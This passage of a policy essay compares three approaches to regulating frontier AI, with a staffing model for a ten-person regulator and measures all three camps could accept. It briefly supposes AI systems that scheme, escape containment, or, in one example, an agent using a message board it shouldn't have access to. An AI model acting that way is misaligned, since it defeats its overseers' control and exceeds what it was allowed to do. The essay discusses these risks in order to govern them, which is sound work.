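People who accept the concentration argument want supervision to begin before a developer relies on a model internally. Stix and colleagues recommend testing for scheming before internal use, limits on who in the company can use the model and for what, a board to oversee these decisions, and confidential reports to government. They also want companies and governments to plan together for emergencies.

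Proposals to regulate frontier AI draw on rules from other dangerous industries. In the United States, a manufacturer that wants to try a new chemical on a small test market must first show the Environmental Protection Agency that the test won't pose an unreasonable risk. The agency can then hold the company to the quantity and number of people it described. New York's law is a little like this, because a large developer will need a current disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in the state. But the statement lists owners, offices and contacts, rather than evidence that the model is safe.

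A permit system would have drawbacks. Chemists know how to test for toxicity, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a model will behave well once it has thousands of copies and wide permissions. Officials might approve models on the developer's word, or delay useful research without improving safety.

Drexler's followers want governments to spend on defences first, for example by paying to fix the software that hospitals and power companies use. No state law in the table requires a developer to give defenders early access to a powerful model, though Anthropic chose to do so with Mythos Preview.

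A duty to share would conflict with the first set of recommendations. If employees are right that their newest models are difficult to contain inside one company, giving those models to forty more organisations would be reckless. As a compromise, the developer could keep the model and share the model's findings, such as a list of software flaws. That would help against hacking, but much less against a pathogen.

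Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, along with research and reporting that reduce uncertainty about the risks. Much of the EU AI Act also focuses on how people use AI. Its "high-risk" category covers uses such as hiring, policing and access to essential services. It includes the bank's credit-scoring models, although credit models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

The weakness of this approach is that it mostly strengthens people outside the developer. Better spam filters and hospital backups limit the damage from an escaped system, but they don't give anyone the power to inspect the company beforehand.

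### A regulator with ten staff

Regulators usually have too few people to watch everything they oversee. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, explains that risk-based regulation became popular partly because it lets an agency send its limited staff where the danger seems greatest. But Fry argues that for some AI technologies nobody can calculate how likely or how severe a bad outcome would be. In those cases, an agency has to rely on a view about where the danger lies.

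Suppose an agency has ten staff and three jobs. They can examine how frontier developers use their models internally, help hospitals and utilities strengthen their defences, or collect incident reports and inspect organisations that use AI. Someone persuaded by the concentration argument might assign eight people to examining developers and one to each other job. A follower of Drexler might assign eight to defences. Narayanan and Kapoor care about both defences and how organisations use AI, so an agency that followed them might assign one person to developers, four to defences and five to incident reports and inspections.

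To compare the risks of each choice, assume that *n* people on a job reduce the danger it addresses to 1/(1 + *n*) of its original size. The first person halves the danger, and each additional person reduces it by less. The formula is invented, but diminishing returns are realistic for much regulatory work.

| Staff on developers / defences / use | Danger left if it lies inside developers | Danger left if it lies in weak defences | Danger left if it lies in careless use |
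|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration argument: 8 / 1 / 1 | 11% | 50% | 50% |
| Drexler: 1 / 8 / 1 | 50% | 11% | 50% |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: 1 / 4 / 5 | 50% | 20% | 17% |
| Mixed: 4 / 3 / 3 | 20% | 25% | 25% |

In this example, the agency should prefer the concentration plan to the mixed one only if it is at least 74% sure that the danger lies inside developers. Few people who have read the evidence on biology models and open-weight hacking tools should be that sure.

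If the agency follows the concentration argument and is wrong, its eight inspectors will know a great deal about one company while a criminal group uses an open-weight model to attack a hospital that nobody helped to defend itself. If it follows Drexler and is wrong, it may have prepared the country well for attacks that public models can carry out, but be surprised by a private model that does something they can't. If it follows Narayanan and Kapoor and is wrong, it will have excellent records of how AI fails in hospitals, but may not hear of the decisive system until it has escaped.

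The mixed plan looks sensible largely because of the formula. If it takes at least six people to understand what a frontier developer is doing, four inspectors will achieve almost nothing, and the agency would do better to hire outside evaluators. New York's law partly addresses this by charging large developers for the cost of running the office that oversees them, so the staff need not stay at ten.

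Most countries face a harder constraint, which more staff can't fix. An Australian regulator, for example, has no right to enter an office in San Francisco. For a country without a frontier developer, the concentration argument mainly recommends diplomacy, such as an agreement that American officials will share what they learn. Until the country has such an agreement, its regulator's ten people are best used on defences and incident reports, even if it fully accepts the argument.

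### Measures all three can accept

People who hold any of the three views have reason to support fast incident reporting. Those worried about internal systems would learn what has gone wrong inside a company, defenders would learn what to prepare for, and Narayanan and Kapoor would get evidence about risks they consider speculative. A good rule would go beyond the state laws by covering near misses and requiring the developer to tell the victim. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach, and a duty to notify within 72 hours of learning the facts would have removed much of that delay.

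The same is true of protection for employees who report dangers. The Illinois law defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who notices an agent using a message board it shouldn't have access to may not qualify, though that engineer is as likely as anyone to see the problem first.

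Both sides also support outside evaluation during training, as the joint statement in Asterisk showed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends it too, along with whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Bengio and Narayanan both reviewed a draft, which doesn't mean that they endorsed it, but people with very different expectations can accept its recommendations. Drexler's followers should want evaluators to tell defenders quickly which new abilities to expect.

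The two views are much harder to reconcile on what should happen after an evaluator finds something alarming. The state laws set no level of risk at which officials can order a developer to stop using a model internally. Someone who thinks one system could be enough to cause a catastrophe will want officials to have that power before they need it. Narayanan and Kapoor have reason to fear that officials would use it against open models and small competitors. Limiting the power to internal use by the largest developers, and having it expire unless a court renewed it, would meet some of their objections. But because it would not cover open-weight models, it would do nothing about the dangers that have already spread.
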